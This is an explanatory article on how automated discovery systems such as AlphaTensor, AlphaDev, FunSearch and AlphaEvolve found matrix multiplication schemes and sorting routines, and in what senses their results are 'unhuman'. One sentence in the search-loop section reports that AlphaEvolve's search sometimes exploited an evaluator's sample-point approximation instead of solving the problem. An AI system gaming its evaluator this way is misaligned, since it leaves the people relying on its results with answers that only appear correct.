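# Unhuman solutions from algorithm and science discovery systems

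## What discovery systems do and what "unhuman" can mean

A discovery system is a computer program that searches for a solution to a problem by proposing many candidates, scoring each one automatically and using the scores to propose better ones. The best-known examples are Google DeepMind's AlphaTensor (2022), AlphaDev (2023), FunSearch (2023) and AlphaEvolve (2025). Together they have found ways of multiplying matrices, routines for sorting short lists, mathematical objects and pieces of production software that beat the best human versions. These results vary in how closely they resemble earlier human work. "Unhuman" can mean at least four things, and whether it describes the results fairly depends on which meaning is used.

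### The search loop

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) introduces AlphaEvolve with a problem about graphs, which are sets of points (vertices) with some pairs joined by lines (edges). The task is to draw as many edges as possible among 50 vertices without making a triangle or a closed loop of four edges. A simple search starts from a random graph and changes one edge at a time. The proposer is the part of the program that picks an edge to add or remove. The evaluator counts the edges and subtracts a penalty for each forbidden loop, and the number it returns is the reward. The program keeps a change only if it raises the reward, a method called hill climbing.

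Suppose the penalty is two points per forbidden loop. A graph with 100 edges and no forbidden loops scores 100. Adding an edge between two vertices that already share a neighbour closes a triangle, so the score drops to 99 or lower and the program undoes the change. If the new edge closes no forbidden loop, the score rises to 101 and the program keeps the edge.

Hill climbing can get stuck far from the best solution. For example, a star graph with one vertex joined to each of the other 49, and no other edges, scores 49. Adding any edge would close a triangle through the centre, and removing one would lose a point, so no single change improves the score. The best possible graph, the Hoffman–Singleton graph, has 175 edges.

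Larger systems have several ways around such dead ends. Evolutionary search keeps a population of candidates, copies the better ones with changes and drops the weak, so one bad candidate does not end the search. Tree search suits problems where a solution is a series of choices, like the moves of a game. The program searches ahead along the promising branches and skips most of the others. Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding the outcomes of its own attempts. When combined with tree search, it typically trains a neural network to estimate which choices are worth trying next and how well the attempt will end. A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text and program code to continue whatever text it receives. If it is given two working programs and the opening line of a third, it will write the third.

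AlphaTensor combines reinforcement learning with tree search. *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022) describes how it treats the search for fast matrix multiplication methods as a single-player game. The board is a tensor, a three-dimensional block of numbers that records which products of matrix entries make up the answer. Each move subtracts one simple block and adds one multiplication to the finished method. The goal is to reach zero in as few moves as possible. In most interesting cases, each step offers more than a trillion possible moves, compared with hundreds in chess and Go. No program can list them all, so a neural network samples some and the tree search compares them. AlphaTensor then trains the network on finished games. *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz,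 Michi and colleagues, 2023) presents AlphaDev, which uses the same approach with processor instructions as the moves.

FunSearch stores what it learns in a pool of programs, not in its language model, which Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) left unchanged throughout *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*. The search uses scores only to choose which earlier programs go into the next prompt. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) presents the system of the same name as FunSearch's successor. It extends the method from one short function to whole files of code.

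| System | What it searches over | What proposes | What scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaTensor (2022) | Lists of coefficients that split a tensor into simple terms | A neural network guiding tree search | Minus one point per move, with a further penalty if the tensor has not reached zero when the game ends |
| AlphaDev (2023) | Sequences of x86 processor instructions | A neural network guiding tree search | Correct output on test inputs, plus program length or measured running time |
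| FunSearch (2023) | A short Python function, usually inside a fixed skeleton | A pretrained language model | A user's function that runs the program and grades its output |
| AlphaEvolve (2025) | Code files of up to hundreds of lines | Two language models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Pro | A user's function that returns one or more scores |

The form in which a system writes its candidates, its representation, makes a large difference. On the 50-vertex problem, a search in the manner of FunSearch would rewrite a short program that draws the graph, rather than change edges directly. Calling a language model takes vastly more compute than flipping an edge, so this kind of search may try thousands or even millions of times fewer candidates. Georgiev and colleagues suggest why it can still do better. The Hoffman–Singleton graph has a short description in code, while the countless unstructured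 graphs on which hill climbing gets stuck may have none, so a search among programs favours simple, structured objects. They offer this only as a possibility, and it shouldn't be taken too far, since a very short program also draws the star.

People still have to define the reward. Novikov and colleagues write that the human defines "What?" and the system works out "How?". Defining the what can be slow. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, describes subject experts who spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and rewards that led to valid solutions. Georgiev and colleagues needed only a few hours on average to set up a problem, but they took their problems from the mathematical literature, and most of these already amounted to bounding some number. Even then, when the evaluation code tested a condition such as positivity only at sample points,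 the search sometimes exploited the approximation instead of solving the problem.

### Four senses of "unhuman"

A result can be unhuman in its *route*, meaning how it was found. Romera-Paredes and colleagues drew on the order of a million samples from their language model, and no mathematician works that way. Nearly everything a discovery system finds is unhuman in this sense, so this sense is the least informative of the four.

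*Form* is how the result looks when written down. A table of thousands of coefficients has an unhuman form if a person would have given a formula.

The *idea* is the trick or strategy that makes a solution work, regardless of notation. Calling an idea unhuman means claiming that specialists had not had it and were unlikely to. Supporting that claim requires comparing the idea with everything they did know, and an old paper in a journal they overlooked can show that the claim is false.

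Last, a result may lack an *explanation* of why it works, even though anyone can check that it does. This depends partly on what people understand at the time, and a later proof or a patient reader can supply the explanation.

One of FunSearch's results is unhuman when written as a list but ordinary when written as code. Romera-Paredes and colleagues wanted large "admissible sets", which are collections of strings of 0s, 1s and 2s that obey certain rules and serve as building blocks in a well-known combinatorics problem. One set they obtained contains 237,984 strings of 24 digits each. The full list runs to about 5.7 million digits, and a person would learn next to nothing from reading it, but the program that generates it is a few lines long.

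Its idea is harder to classify as human or unhuman, because the researchers contributed to it. They noticed that an earlier FunSearch program, written for a smaller set, treated the coordinates in four groups of three. They confirmed that the smaller set had a matching symmetry and then restricted the system's search to symmetric sets. This shrank the search enough that the system could find the larger set.

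The opposite mismatch can also occur. AlphaEvolve often evolves a program that searches for a good object instead of one that describes it, and Georgiev and colleagues found such programs hard to interpret. The objects the programs found were still well-defined mathematics, and in one case they inspired a further paper by Terence Tao, one of the study's four co-authors.

### The warning against anthropomorphism

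People working on AI safety raised this question before any of these systems existed. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2006), who writes about the risks of AI, gave the classic warning in a draft chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Oxford University Press, 2008). He argued that humans evolved to predict other people by imagining themselves in the same position, which worked because every powerful intelligence our ancestors met was human, and that we still do this when we try to predict something that isn't human.

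Yudkowsky cites an experiment by the psychologists Barrett and Keil. Their subjects firmly said they believed God could be in many places at once, but when they retold stories about God, they described a being in one place doing one thing at a time. Another group heard the same stories about a superintelligent computer named Uncomp and made the same mistake to a lesser degree. Yudkowsky says biologists made a similar mistake in their work. Early on, they tried to predict what natural selection would do by asking what they would do in its position, and they began to correct the resulting errors only in the late 1960s.

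Yudkowsky also argues from the size of the space of possible minds. He pictures all humans as a tiny circle within that space, which sits inside a still larger space of optimization processes, meaning anything that reliably steers towards some outcome. Two AI designs, he writes, might be "less similar to one another than you are to a petunia". Natural selection is an optimization process but not a mind, since it builds complex machinery without thinking. The evolutionary search in FunSearch and AlphaEvolve borrows its basic procedure from natural selection, so his argument applies fairly directly to discovery systems, whatever one believes about machine minds.

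*Taking the AI's Perspective*, part of the online material for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a later example in which beetles were selected for low population growth. Some became worse at laying eggs, some spent longer as juveniles, and some became cannibals that ate larvae. None ate less, which a human planner might have hoped for. The selection pressure did not depend on which solutions people would find acceptable.

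All this suggests that asking "what would I do?" is a poor way to predict what an optimizer will produce. The product may still look familiar, though. Some problems may have few good solutions, in which case very different searches will find the same ones. *Discovering novel algorithms with AlphaTensor* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022) reports that AlphaTensor began with no knowledge of existing methods and still rediscovered the one that the mathematician Volker Strassen found in 1969.

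### Move 37

The stock example of an unhuman solution is move 37 in the second game of Go between DeepMind's program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. They played five games in Seoul in March 2016, and AlphaGo won four. In *From games to biology and beyond*, DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis (2026) recalls that the move was so unconventional that professional commentators at first took it for a mistake. About a hundred moves later, the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo. Hassabis now uses the phrase "Move 37" for other systems too, and says AlphaEvolve had its own "Move 37 moment" when it found a new way of multiplying matrices.

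In its account of the match, Google put the chance of a human playing the move at 1 in 10,000. It gave the same figure for Lee's 78th move in the fourth game, played days later, which won him that game. So the figure measures how rare a move is among human players, and doesn't show that no human could play it.

In Google Arts & Culture's *The story of AlphaGo*, Hassabis says that anyone can play an original move by playing at random, and that a move is creative only if it also works. In the same piece Fan Hui, a professional who had lost to AlphaGo five months before the Seoul match, says that Move 37 goes against all conventional teaching and that no experienced player would have chosen it. He attributes the move to the system's freedom from human tradition. That explanation better fits AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, which began from random play. The AlphaGo that faced Lee started from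 thousands of expert games and only afterwards improved by playing against itself, as Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* describes.

Of the four senses of "unhuman", Move 37 fits "idea" best. Its form was ordinary, a black stone on a grid, and the rest of the game partly explained it. Hassabis writes that true invention would mean devising a game as deep as Go, whereas AlphaGo found a new strategy within Go.

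### The opposite expectation

Yudkowsky wrote his chapter before language models were trained on much of what people have written. That training is a reason to expect the opposite of what he warned about. Quintin Pope argues in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* that machine-learning systems differ mainly because of their training data, and that AI systems should occupy only a small corner of the space of possible minds, as humans do. If the training data are human writing, it is natural to expect that corner to be near ours.

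Romera-Paredes and colleagues make a similar point about discovery systems. They say that a language model trained on human code is naturally biased towards code with humanlike traits. Traditional genetic programming, which evolves programs through random changes, has no such bias. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) lists interpretability and ease of debugging among the practical benefits of a scheduling rule that the system wrote for Google's data centres.

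Yudkowsky's side can reply that the language model only proposes programs. The evaluator doesn't score familiar programs higher unless somebody designs it to, and thousands of rounds of selection could carry a program far from anything in the training data, even if every edit looked like one a programmer would make. FunSearch also favours shorter programs when choosing which ones to build on, and short programs are easier to read whoever wrote them. Some of the legibility that Romera-Paredes and colleagues report may therefore come from the selection rule and the choice of Python, and human training data may contribute less than it seems.

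Comparing the four systems is not enough to settle this. The two trained without human text, AlphaTensor and AlphaDev, also output coefficients and processor instructions, while the two with language models output code in ordinary programming languages. If the first pair's output looks stranger, either the proposer or the representation might be the reason. A clean test would keep the representation and the evaluator fixed and change only the proposer.

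## Searching for matrix multiplication schemes

Matrix multiplication comes close to being that test. Since 2022, people have used a trained neural network, a plain random walk and programs evolved by language models to search for schemes that multiply small matrices (grids of numbers) with fewer multiplications than the textbook method. In each case, the schemes are written in the same form. Volker Strassen found the most famous scheme of this kind in 1969.

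### Strassen's seven products

A matrix is a rectangular grid of numbers. Each entry of the product C = AB combines a row of A with a column of B, so for 2 × 2 matrices the top-left entry is c₁₁ = a₁₁b₁₁ + a₁₂b₂₁. Each of the four entries takes two multiplications, for a total of eight. Strassen's scheme needs seven, one for each row of the table below. For each row, it multiplies the sum in the second column by the sum in the third, then adds the result to the outputs in the last column, or subtracts it where the output has a minus sign.

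| Product | From A | From B | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| m₁ | a₁₁ + a₂₂ | b₁₁ + b₂₂ | c₁₁ + c₂₂ |
| m₂ | a₂₁ + a₂₂ | b₁₁ | c₂₁ − c₂₂ |
| m₃ | a₁₁ | b₁₂ − b₂₂ | c₁₂ + c₂₂ |
| m₄ | a₂₂ | b₂₁ − b₁₁ | c₁₁ + c₂₁ |
| m₅ | a₁₁ + a₁₂ | b₂₂ | c₁₂ − c₁₁ |
| m₆ | a₂₁ − a₁₁ | b₁₁ + b₁₂ | c₂₂ |
| m₇ | a₁₂ − a₂₂ | b₂₁ + b₂₂ | c₁₁ |

To check the top-left output, collect the rows that mention c₁₁, which gives m₁ + m₄ − m₅ + m₇, and multiply out:

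- m₁ = a₁₁b₁₁ + a₁₁b₂₂ + a₂₂b₁₁ + a₂₂b₂₂
- m₄ = a₂₂b₂₁ − a₂₂b₁₁
- −m₅ = −a₁₁b₂₂ − a₁₂b₂₂
- m₇ = a₁₂b₂₁ + a₁₂b₂₂ − a₂₂b₂₁ − a₂₂b₂₂

Everything cancels except a₁₁b₁₁ + a₁₂b₂₁, as it should.

The same table also describes a tensor. The tensor for 2 × 2 multiplication has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 cells, one for each choice of an entry of A, an entry of B and an entry of C. A cell holds 1 if the product of its two inputs belongs in its output, and 0 otherwise. Eight cells hold a 1. Each row of the table defines a "rank-one" block, in which every cell is the product of one number from each of three lists of coefficients. For m₁ all three lists are (1, 0, 0, 1), and the block puts a 1 in eight cells, only two of which should have one. The other six blocks each supply one of the missing 1s, and together they cancel all the errors. The seven blocks add up exactly to the tensor, so the scheme is a rank-7 decomposition.

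*Flip Graphs for Matrix Multiplication* (Kauers and Moosbauer, 2022) reports that 2 × 2 matrices can't be multiplied with six multiplications, and that Strassen's scheme is essentially the only way to do it with seven. The minimum for 3 × 3 matrices is unknown. The best scheme the paper lists uses 23 multiplications, and the best proof of impossibility rules out only 18 or fewer.

### Why one saved multiplication matters

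Strassen's scheme is not worthwhile for two 2 × 2 matrices of ordinary numbers, since it saves one multiplication but uses 18 additions where the textbook method uses four. It helps with large matrices because it can be applied recursively. The scheme treats each quarter of a large matrix as a single entry, so it needs seven products of half-size matrices instead of eight, and each of those products can be computed the same way. Two 4 × 4 matrices therefore need 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64. Two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices, after ten rounds of halving, need about 282 million instead of 1.07 billion.

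The extra additions matter less as the matrices grow, because adding two N × N matrices takes only N² steps. A scheme that multiplies n × n matrices with R multiplications takes roughly N to the power logₙ R steps to multiply N × N matrices. For Strassen's scheme the power is about 2.81. A 4 × 4 scheme with 48 multiplications instead of 49 would lower it to about 2.79, which saves another tenth of the multiplications at size 1,024.

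Strassen's scheme can be applied recursively only if it still works when the entries are themselves matrices, for which XY and YX are usually different. It does work on these blocks, because every product keeps the factor from A on the left and the factor from B on the right, and the check above never swapped two factors.

### AlphaTensor's game

In each move of its game, AlphaTensor adds one row to a table like Strassen's and subtracts that row's block from the tensor. Strassen's scheme takes seven moves. The coefficients in each row's three lists must come from a small set that Fawzi and colleagues fixed in advance, such as the whole numbers from −2 to 2. If the tensor reaches zero, the blocks add up to the original tensor, so the rows form a correct scheme and no separate proof is needed.

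With a reward of −1 per move, the total for a finished game is minus the rank. A game that runs out of moves gets a further penalty equal to an upper bound on the rank of the remaining tensor. This bound is at least the number of moves a perfect player would still have needed, so a player gains nothing by stalling.

The number of non-zero cells is a poor measure of progress in this game. The 2 × 2 board starts with eight, and each move of the textbook method clears one. Any of Strassen's seven moves, played first, increases the number. For example, m₁ raises it to twelve. A program that always cleared as many cells as it could would find the eight-multiplication method and miss Strassen's.

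AlphaTensor therefore needs to look ahead. Its tree search simulates many continuations, returning most often to moves that the network rates highly and that have scored well so far. Fawzi and colleagues made the network's estimates of the final score optimistic because one excellent game matters more than a good average. They also merged positions reached by the same moves in different orders.

Early in training, a network has few good games to learn from. Splitting a tensor into few terms is very hard (NP-hard), but it is easy to pick random terms and add them up to make a tensor. Fawzi and colleagues made five million tensors this way, each with a known solution, and trained the network on them alongside its own games. Training on both worked much better than training on either alone, even though random tensors don't have the properties of the matrix multiplication tensor.

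AlphaTensor also played in about 100,000 random coordinate systems at once. Changing coordinates changes the numbers that represent matrix multiplication but not its rank. Success in any one system was enough, because a scheme found there can be converted back to the usual coordinates. The converted scheme may contain coefficients outside the permitted set, so using many coordinate systems also widened the search. One network handled every size up to 5 × 5, and training took about a week.

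### What AlphaTensor found

The best-known result is a scheme for multiplying 4 × 4 matrices with 47 multiplications, two fewer than Strassen's scheme applied twice. It works only in arithmetic modulo 2, where the only numbers are 0 and 1 and 1 + 1 = 0. Addition and subtraction are the same operation there, so terms can cancel that would not cancel in ordinary arithmetic. For ordinary arithmetic, AlphaTensor reduced the number of multiplications needed to multiply a 4 × 5 matrix by a 5 × 5 matrix from 80 to 76. That scheme has whole-number coefficients, so it works in every number system.

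For 4 × 4 matrices in ordinary arithmetic, AlphaTensor found no scheme with fewer than 49 multiplications. The only 49-multiplication scheme known before was Strassen's applied twice. Fawzi and colleagues report that AlphaTensor found more than 14,000 others, no two of which are related by a symmetry, so the known scheme was less special than people had thought.

Fawzi and colleagues used AlphaTensor to find schemes for multiplying a skew-symmetric matrix by a vector, for sizes 3 to 6. In a skew-symmetric matrix, aⱼᵢ = −aᵢⱼ, so half the entries determine the rest. The researchers noticed a pattern in these schemes, extended it to every size n and proved that it works. The general method takes (n − 1)(n + 2)/2 multiplications, about half of the n² that earlier methods used, and for large n no method can do substantially better.

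The saving comes from using one product in two rows. Row i of the answer contains the term aᵢⱼbⱼ, and row j contains −aᵢⱼbᵢ. Adding the product aᵢⱼ(bᵢ + bⱼ) to row i and subtracting it from row j gives both terms, but leaves an extra term in each row. The extra terms in row i all share the factor bᵢ, so one more multiplication per row removes them together. This simple version uses n(n + 1)/2 multiplications, one more than the scheme that Fawzi and colleagues proved.

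### Flip graphs

In the same month as the AlphaTensor paper, Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer announced that they could beat one of its records with a method that involved no learning. They start from a correct scheme and keep rewriting it. Suppose two rows of the table share a factor x, so that x·y goes to output p and x·z goes to output q. Sending x·(y + z) to p and x·z to q − p gives the same result. This rewrite is called a "flip". A flip doesn't reduce the number of multiplications, but after enough flips, three rows may contain the products x·y, x·z and x·(y + z). The last is the sum of the other two, so they can drop that multiplication.

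The flip graph has a point for every correct scheme (counting equivalent ones as one) and a line for every such step. The search is a random walk on this graph. Kauers and Moosbauer could take a hundred million steps in minutes using almost no memory. For 2 × 2 matrices modulo 2, Strassen's scheme is only eight steps from the textbook method. For 3 × 3, more than 95% of walks of ten million steps reached 23 multiplications, the same number as in the scheme Julian Laderman published in 1976, and none reached 22.

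Starting from the textbook method, they matched the best known count for every size up to 5 × 5 except 5 × 5 itself. For 4 × 4 by 4 × 5, they found schemes with 60 multiplications modulo 2 and 62 in any number system, where AlphaTensor had needed 63 in both. For 5 × 5 modulo 2, they started from AlphaTensor's 96-multiplication scheme and found one with 95 within seconds. They also lowered the 5 × 5 record for all number systems from 98 to 97. In 2025, Moosbauer and Michael Poole lowered that record to 93 by restricting the walk to schemes with a chosen symmetry. FunSearch's users had narrowed their search for admissible sets in much the same way.

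Kauers and Moosbauer also tried to carry the 47-multiplication schemes over to ordinary numbers. A scheme with whole-number coefficients must work modulo 2, 4, 8 and so on, and extending a scheme from one modulus to the next only requires solving a set of linear equations. None of the more than 100,000 schemes they had collected could be extended even to modulo 4, so none of them is a whole-number scheme reduced modulo 2.

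AlphaTensor and the flip graph allow a partly controlled comparison, because they write their schemes in the same form but differ in what proposes the next step. A large trained network and a random walk both produced tables of small coefficients, often with the same number of rows. This suggests that these schemes look odd more because of the problem and its notation than because of neural networks. The control is imperfect because a flip walk visits only correct schemes, while AlphaTensor is penalized for unfinished ones. Matching row counts are also weak evidence that the two collections resemble each other in detail.

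### Forty-eight multiplications

In 2025 AlphaEvolve, which evolves programs instead of playing moves, found a scheme for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers (numbers of the form a + bi, where i is the square root of −1) with 48 multiplications. It also cut the number of multiplications for a 3 × 4 matrix times a 4 × 7 matrix from 66 to 63, again with complex entries.

Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025) then showed in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* that the scheme doesn't need complex numbers. They used the same freedom to change coordinates that AlphaTensor had exploited. Inserting an invertible matrix U and its inverse between A and B leaves the product unchanged, since AB = (AU)(U⁻¹B). This can change every coefficient in the scheme, but not the number of rows. They found a change of coordinates that turns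 AlphaEvolve's scheme into one with only rational coefficients, which works in any number system that allows halving. The same technique worked for the 63-multiplication scheme.

They also show the reverse, choosing coordinates that put i into Strassen's own scheme. Someone who saw only that version might find it quite alien. The complex numbers in AlphaEvolve's scheme likewise came from how it was written and had little to do with its idea. The count of 48 multiplications was not entirely new either. Dumas and colleagues mention an earlier announcement of a similar result, and Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2026), in *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices*, add that this earlier scheme requires complex numbers.

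The 2026 paper finds a scheme in the same family that is less affected by rounding errors. In one measure, its error bound grows like n to the power 2.335, compared with 2.628 for the earlier rational scheme. The new scheme needs more arithmetic, about 9.9 operations for every 8.2 in the earlier one. Strassen's scheme still has the best bound in another common measure.

| Matrices | Number system | Multiplications | Found with |
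|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 by 4 × 4 | Modulo 2 | 49 → 47 | AlphaTensor |
| 4 × 5 by 5 × 5 | Any | 80 → 76 | AlphaTensor |
| 4 × 4 by 4 × 5 | Modulo 2 | 63 → 60 | Flip graphs |
| 4 × 4 by 4 × 5 | Any | 63 → 62 | Flip graphs |
| 5 × 5 by 5 × 5 | Modulo 2 | 98 → 96 → 95 | AlphaTensor, then flip graphs |
| 5 × 5 by 5 × 5 | Any | 98 → 97 → 93 | Flip graphs, then flip graphs with symmetry |
| 4 × 4 by 4 × 4 | Complex | 49 → 48 | AlphaEvolve |
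| 4 × 4 by 4 × 4 | Any that allows halving | 49 → 48 | A change of coordinates by Dumas and colleagues |
| 3 × 4 by 4 × 7 | Complex, then rational | 66 → 63 | AlphaEvolve, then a change of coordinates |

Flip graphs produced many of the small records of 2026. *Fast Matrix Multiplication in Small Formats* (2026) tracks 680 schemes, all with rational coefficients or simpler ones. Only 29 beat what Strassen's scheme would achieve at their size, including a new one for 4 × 4 by 4 × 10. Much of the recent work simplifies schemes without reducing the number of multiplications. In March, 117 of the 680 schemes needed whole numbers other than −1, 0 and 1 as coefficients. By June, *Meta Flip Graph meets Serendipitous Product* (2026) had reduced that group to 18, and it also listed new schemes that beat Strassen's rate. For 3 × 3 matrices, the number of multiplications has stayed at 23, and researchers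 now compete to reduce the number of additions. *So Many Ways to Multiply 3×3 Matrices* (2026) cites a series of papers whose titles give 60 additions, then 58, 56, 55 and 52.

### The objection from commuting entries

A sceptic can point out that 48 multiplications for 4 × 4 matrices is old news. Shmuel Winograd published a method in 1968 that uses 48, and Abraham Waksman got it down to 46 in 1970, for number systems that allow halving. Both counts are correct. Winograd's method rests on an identity for a sum of two products:

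x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ = (x₁ + y₂)(x₂ + y₁) − x₁x₂ − y₁y₂

This uses three multiplications in place of two, but x₁x₂ involves only a row of A, so the method computes it once and reuses it for every column of B. Similarly, y₁y₂ involves only a column of B and is reused for every row of A. For 4 × 4 matrices, each of the 16 outputs needs two products of its own, which makes 32. The four rows of A and four columns of B need two each, which adds 16, for a total of 48.

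Multiplying out the right-hand side gives y₂x₂ where the left-hand side has x₂y₂. These are equal for numbers but usually not for blocks of a larger matrix, so the identity fails when used recursively. Winograd's method can still save work at the last level, where the entries are numbers, but this saves at most a constant factor and doesn't change the power of N. AlphaEvolve's scheme and its rational version keep A on the left and B on the right throughout, as Strassen's does, so they can be used recursively. The objection is therefore right that 4 × 4 matrices had already been multiplied with 48 multiplications, but it doesn't affect the record for recursive schemes. *Exploring Commutative Matrix Multiplication Schemes via Flip Graphs* (2025) treats the search for schemes with commuting entries as a separate problem.

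### Which schemes people can follow

Anyone with a computer can check that these schemes are correct. For 4 × 4 matrices, this means checking 4,096 equations in the coefficients. A user in the Lean community's chat verified AlphaEvolve's scheme by using ordinary algebra software to expand the formula and compare it with the textbook product. But the schemes vary a lot in how easy it is to see why they exist.

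Flip graphs derive schemes through chains of simple steps. The chain from the textbook method to Strassen's scheme is eight steps long, short enough to read, and Kauers and Moosbauer call it a new explanation of why the scheme exists. *Strassen's algorithm via orbit flip graphs* (2025) revisits the same derivation. In *Flip Graphs for Polynomial Multiplication*, Chen and Kauers (2025) also use flips to derive Karatsuba's algorithm, a classic human shortcut for multiplying polynomials. Equally simple steps lead to the 47-multiplication schemes modulo 2, but that search allowed up to a million steps for each multiplication saved, and reading them would not show anyone why 47 is possible.

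Symmetry makes a scheme easier for people to understand. A symmetry of a scheme is a change of coordinates that only shuffles its rows, so a few rows and the symmetries generate the rest. Strassen's scheme has many symmetries, as does the 3 × 3 scheme that Laderman found by hand. Mathematicians have since used symmetry to derive Laderman's scheme from a variant of Strassen's. Dumas and colleagues show that AlphaEvolve's 48-multiplication scheme also has symmetries, and write out four that generate many of the others. They say the origins of such symmetries remain unclear in both human and machine schemes.

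That puts the 48-multiplication scheme somewhere in the middle. It was found by an unhuman route and consists of 2,304 coefficients, which in the 2026 version are mostly zeros, halves and quarters. Specialists can describe its structure, but they have no derivation that would have led them to it. It is doubtful that its idea is unhuman, because the same count had been announced earlier. The 47-multiplication schemes look more like bare tables. Fawzi and colleagues print theirs as a list of products, and it has no whole-number counterpart that might help explain it. The skew-symmetric result is at the opposite end from these, because people replaced the machine's tables with a rule and a proof.

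AlphaTensor could also rediscover familiar ideas. Fawzi and colleagues gave it the tensor for cyclic convolution, a common operation in signal processing, and had it work in arithmetic modulo 17. The tables it produced contained the discrete Fourier transform, which engineers had used for decades.

### The exponent

Small schemes also bear on the older question of how far the power of N can fall if schemes of any size are allowed. Mathematicians call this limit the exponent of matrix multiplication. Until autumn 2026, the bounds on it came from increasingly elaborate refinements of human methods. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) gives the last two of these bounds as 2.371339 and 2.371177. *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (2026) cites a paper that used AlphaEvolve to improve the bound on the exponent.

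In October, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent is at most 9/4, or 2.25, over the complex numbers. In November it proved that 9/4 is the exact value over every field, with the statement formalized in the proof language Lean. Maier (2026) notes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that many researchers had expected the answer to be 2. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson had never shared their confidence. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), he was more startled that anyone could prove the exponent is above 2 than by the value itself.

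Unlike a table of coefficients, the October proof shows that fast schemes exist without producing one. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) records that it gives "no competitive finite matrix size". People supplied explicit algorithms within the month. Shpilka (2026) gave one in *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*, and three days later Pass gave another that works with whole numbers throughout.

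Pass builds on a trick from OpenAI's proof. Suppose we need to multiply a polynomial A by each of the polynomials P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on. We instead multiply A by the differences P₁ − zP₂, P₂ − zP₃ and so on, of which there is one fewer. We then multiply the results by 1, z, z² and so on, and add them up. The middle terms cancel, leaving AP₁ and the last product on the list, shifted far to the right. We can read off AP₁ and then use the results for the differences to recover the other products one by one. This alone saves nothing, because the differences are slightly longer than the original polynomials. But the sum has a gap of zeros between its two remaining pieces, with room for part of one more product. The saving comes from that extra product, and Pass repeats the trick in many variables until it yields an identity like Strassen's.

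The idea came from a machine, and four weeks later a human expert could isolate, generalize and explain it. The algorithm is useless in practice because its constants are enormous. The exact exponent also doesn't settle the small cases. The November preprint gives a lower bound for each size, but for two 4 × 4 matrices it is 12 multiplications, far below 48.

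## Searching for sorting routines

Sorting is a second case in which very different searches have used the same notation. AlphaDev searched for short programs that sort a few numbers, and other researchers later searched for the same kind of program without a neural network.

Large sorting programs depend on these small ones. A method such as quicksort splits a long list into shorter and shorter pieces, then passes the shortest to a routine written for exactly three, four or five items. A program can call these routines thousands of times to sort one long list, so programmers care about every instruction in them.

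### A sorting network for three items

A sorting network is a fixed list of steps, each of which compares the values at two positions and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. Three positions A, B and C need three steps: compare B with C, then A with C, then A with B. These steps turn 9, 8, 7 into 9, 7, 8, then 8, 7, 9, then 7, 8, 9.

A sorting network's steps are the same whatever the numbers are, which suits modern processors. An ordinary if-statement makes a program branch, and to avoid waiting, the processor predicts which branch the program will take. With unsorted numbers, it often predicts wrongly and has to discard work. A network can avoid branches by using conditional moves, instructions that copy a value only if the last comparison gave a particular result.

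The human benchmarks that AlphaDev had to beat were 18 instructions for sorting three items, 28 for four and 46 for five. On x86 processors, each compare-and-swap takes four instructions. The first copies one value into a spare register (a storage slot inside the processor), because a conditional move overwrites its target. The second compares the two values, and two conditional moves then put the smaller and the larger in place. Sorting three items takes three compare-and-swaps, or 12 instructions, plus six to load the items from memory and store them back. Four items need five compare-and-swaps, and five items need nine.

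### AlphaDev's game

AlphaDev builds a routine by playing a game in which each move adds one instruction to the end of the program. Mankowitz and colleagues define the state of the game as the program so far and the contents of memory and the registers after it runs on a set of test inputs. One part of the neural network reads the program and another reads the stored values. The researchers ruled out some moves in advance, such as two comparisons in a row.

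The reward has one part for correctness and one for speed. To score correctness, the evaluator runs the program on the test inputs and compares the results with the sorted lists. Three items have only 13 possible orderings, counting ties, so the evaluator can test them all.

Mankowitz and colleagues used the number of instructions as a stand-in for running time in routines that sort a fixed number of items. The correlation between the two was 1.00 among correct three-item routines. Instruction count is a poor stand-in for routines that accept lists of varying length. The correlation was −0.02 for lists of up to four items and −0.68 for lists of up to five, where longer programs tended to run faster. AlphaDev therefore had to optimize measured time for these routines. Measuring is slow, so the network learned to predict running time, and the system measured fewer than 0.002% of the programs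 it generated.

Rewarding speed directly can make programs longer. On a programming competition problem, AlphaDev's solution had 29 instructions and the human one had 13, but AlphaDev's took about 12% less time because it replaced slow multiplications with additions and subtractions.

### The swap move

AlphaDev's three-item routine has 17 instructions, one fewer than the network. Mankowitz and colleagues call the trick behind this the "swap move".

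After the network's first step, B is no larger than C. The second step puts the larger of A and C last and keeps the smaller one, m. The third step compares m with B and puts the smaller first, so the first output is the minimum of all three values. Since B is no larger than C, computing the minimum of A and B is enough.

In the 17-instruction routine that the researchers published, the last comparison is between B and the original A, which is still in its own register. There are two cases:

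- If A is no larger than B, the order is A, B, C. A is already in the register for the first output, and B goes in the middle.
- If A is larger than B, then B is the smallest. It overwrites A, and m is already in the register for the middle output.

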